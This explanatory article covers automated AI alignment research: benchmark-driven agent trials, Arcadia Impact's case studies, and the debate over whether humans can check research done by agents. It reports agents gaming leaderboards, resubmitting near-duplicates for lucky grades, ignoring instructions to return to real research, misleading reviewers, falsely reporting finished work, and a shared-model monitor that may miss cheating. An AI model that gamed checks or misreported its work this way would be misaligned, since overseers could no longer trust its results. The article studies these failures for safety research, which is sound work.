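Varying the tests made a clearer difference than varying the ideas. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve on, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it worsened results on a third benchmark. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark, also improved results on their own benchmark but made almost no progress on average on others.

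Agents may also keep pushing a score higher well after doing so has stopped being useful. On deception, the winning method did no better in the Petri audit than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the mid-leaderboard method achieved most of the winner's gain. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and present the pattern as a question for further study. If the pattern holds up, a developer should move some computing time from late improvements to new tests or neglected directions.

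A monitor searched the transcripts for cheating and confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, agents tried to imitate the benchmarks or mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 led to a reported method. The true number could be higher, because the monitor, like the agents, was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and may have overlooked cheating that the agents considered acceptable.

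Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the safety gap in the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had tested more than 50 solutions against that audit, and the released model's training had to do much more than score well on ten failures.

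### Running the same project twice

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has looked more closely at what agents do during such runs. Its researchers gave teams of four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard, and interrupted copies of the agents' conversations to ask what the agents were working on. The researchers warn that agents could lie in these check-ins, but found the answers surprisingly useful.

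In the simplest case, agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor, and another was tuning its method directly to the withheld test. A third had decided the test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit that noise.

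In another task, agents tried to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. Their first attempts reached the maximum leaderboard score. The agents then invented harder tests and used them to find a better method. Arcadia's researchers considered this by far their most successful run. They suspect that the agents worked towards the task's purpose because they could no longer raise their score.

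The last task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers. Language models graded the post. The agents worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting almost the same text until it got a lucky grade, so the post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. When the researchers told them to go back to real research, they mostly continued to chase the score. One agent started collecting new data after a restart cleared its memory, but it returned to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

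The agents behaved very differently on the blog post and hidden behaviour tasks, although neither task had a useful leaderboard. This is possibly because the agents could check for themselves whether a hidden behaviour had survived, but had only the noisy grades to judge whether a blog post was right.

Arcadia's researchers repeated two of the projects, and the agents behaved in much the same way. In the second run on hidden behaviours, they again noticed that the score had reached its maximum, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. For the blog post, the researchers switched from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, ran it for longer and did not intervene. The agents again resubmitted their work, hoping for a lucky grade. Both teams chose the same unusual main evidence, the share of changes to a widely used testing program that Claude had written.

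Rerunning a project may therefore not give a developer an independent second opinion. These are informal case studies with one repeat each, and every agent was a version of Claude. A rerun with another company's model would show whether the similarity comes from the task or from the model.

### The argument about undetected errors

All these trials had some kind of score, even if a bad one. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no trustworthy score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents are not secretly working against their developers.

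The argument starts from the premise that nobody can safely assess a very capable AI system by putting it in a position to cause a catastrophe and seeing what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. For example, researchers can calculate PGR exactly because they have the correct labels, but people supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have them. Somebody still has to judge whether a method that works for a small student and a smaller teacher would also work in that situation.

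The next difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose that agents write ten papers, each giving some reason to think that the next system is safe. Together they would be reassuring if the reasons were independent, but they may all rest on one assumption about how language models work. If that assumption is false, all ten reasons could fail, just as retests with a shared flaw let the same false results through. Even if every paper is correct about its own experiment, the overall conclusion could be far too confident. The August trial is partly like this, since Claude models proposed the methods, monitored the code, conducted the audits and graded the results.

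Choosing what to study is another problem of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, but it is the part of their argument most relevant to exploration. Somebody has to decide whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A leaderboard can rank only the methods that agents tried. If 98% of proposals use one technique, each may be sound, and only someone who knows the alternatives will notice what is missing.

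Bowkis and colleagues call such work *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and copies of a model share blind spots. Eventually, the agents' arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

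Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get the same chance, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

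They see two ways to train agents for this work, neither of which is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agents will learn to predict a bad measure. Developers could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. People would then have to combine the easier judgements, which requires knowing how far their uncertainties overlap.

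The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own. As evidence that current models make relevant errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Somebody caught these errors, so the figures show that models will mislead people, but not that people fail to notice. Nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more errors in research done by AI than in comparable research done by humans. Automated checkers' near-perfect detection of known errors in policy studies suggests that they are also improving quickly, although such a benchmark can include only errors that somebody has recognised.

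The argument also makes the success of Arcadia's best run harder to judge. Its agents did well partly because they replaced a useless measure with one they designed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that measures designed by agents may contain flaws that people find hard to spot, and that these flaws would carry over into all later work that uses the measures.

### How much people will be able to check

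Two influential optimists answered much of the Institute's paper before it appeared. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the April report, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They have PGR for weak-to-strong supervision, automated audits for the behaviour of finished models, and simulated attacks for safeguards. In other areas, he argues, they could write a detailed marking scheme and keep improving it until agents found it hard to exploit.

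Leike also thinks that developers only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they have reason to trust. It can then continue the work of aligning a superintelligence. Because its research would be at a human level, human experts could understand it. If the agents lack taste, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

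He acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. His remedy for poor taste also depends on how well the filter works and, as with any retest, on whether the replications are independent.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the Institute's paper, made a similar objection in a reply to Leike. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model would lose this protection. He added that developers can't simply have people check the fuzzy parts, because all the work involves small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike answered that most of these judgements don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and could then correct shared errors by changing the agents' instructions. He agreed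 that getting better work from models on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic for a somewhat different reason. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was worthwhile and how to interpret it, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little to evaluate the work except think and argue.

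Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the middle group, where he thinks people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He also expects companies to spend heavily on evaluating AI research in fields such as biology, and some of their methods should carry over to alignment. Developers could then use automated empirical researchers to test ways of supervising AI, examine models' internal workings and detect deception. The results would help them decide how far to trust agents with conceptual research.

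Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes similar distinctions in *Three types of automated alignment work*, but separates experiments from the direct work of making a particular system safer. The August trial was mostly direct work, so its success is only indirect evidence about the research that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate.

The researchers disagree less about tasks with a good metric than the titles of these works suggest. Chen and colleagues even cite the Institute's paper to explain why they chose problems with objective benchmarks. The disagreement is about how much judgement remains once agents have done the measurable work, and whether people can supply it.

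Leike expects that judgement to be a small part of the work, and expects experts to recognise mistakes in research at their own level. Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of what is needed to reach a human-level AI researcher. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is unreliable precisely when combining evidence, and that more empirical results could make the task harder by adding evidence that overlaps in unknown ways. If they are right, reading and understanding each paper would not be enough to assess safety.

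Experiments could settle some of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team and human reviewers try to find them. They also suggest giving agents records of finished human projects they have never seen, and comparing how the agents continue the work with what the researchers did. Both experiments would test judgement against a known answer. The first would be more informative if many papers shared some of the hidden errors, because Leike's repeated replications would be least likely to remove errors of that kind.
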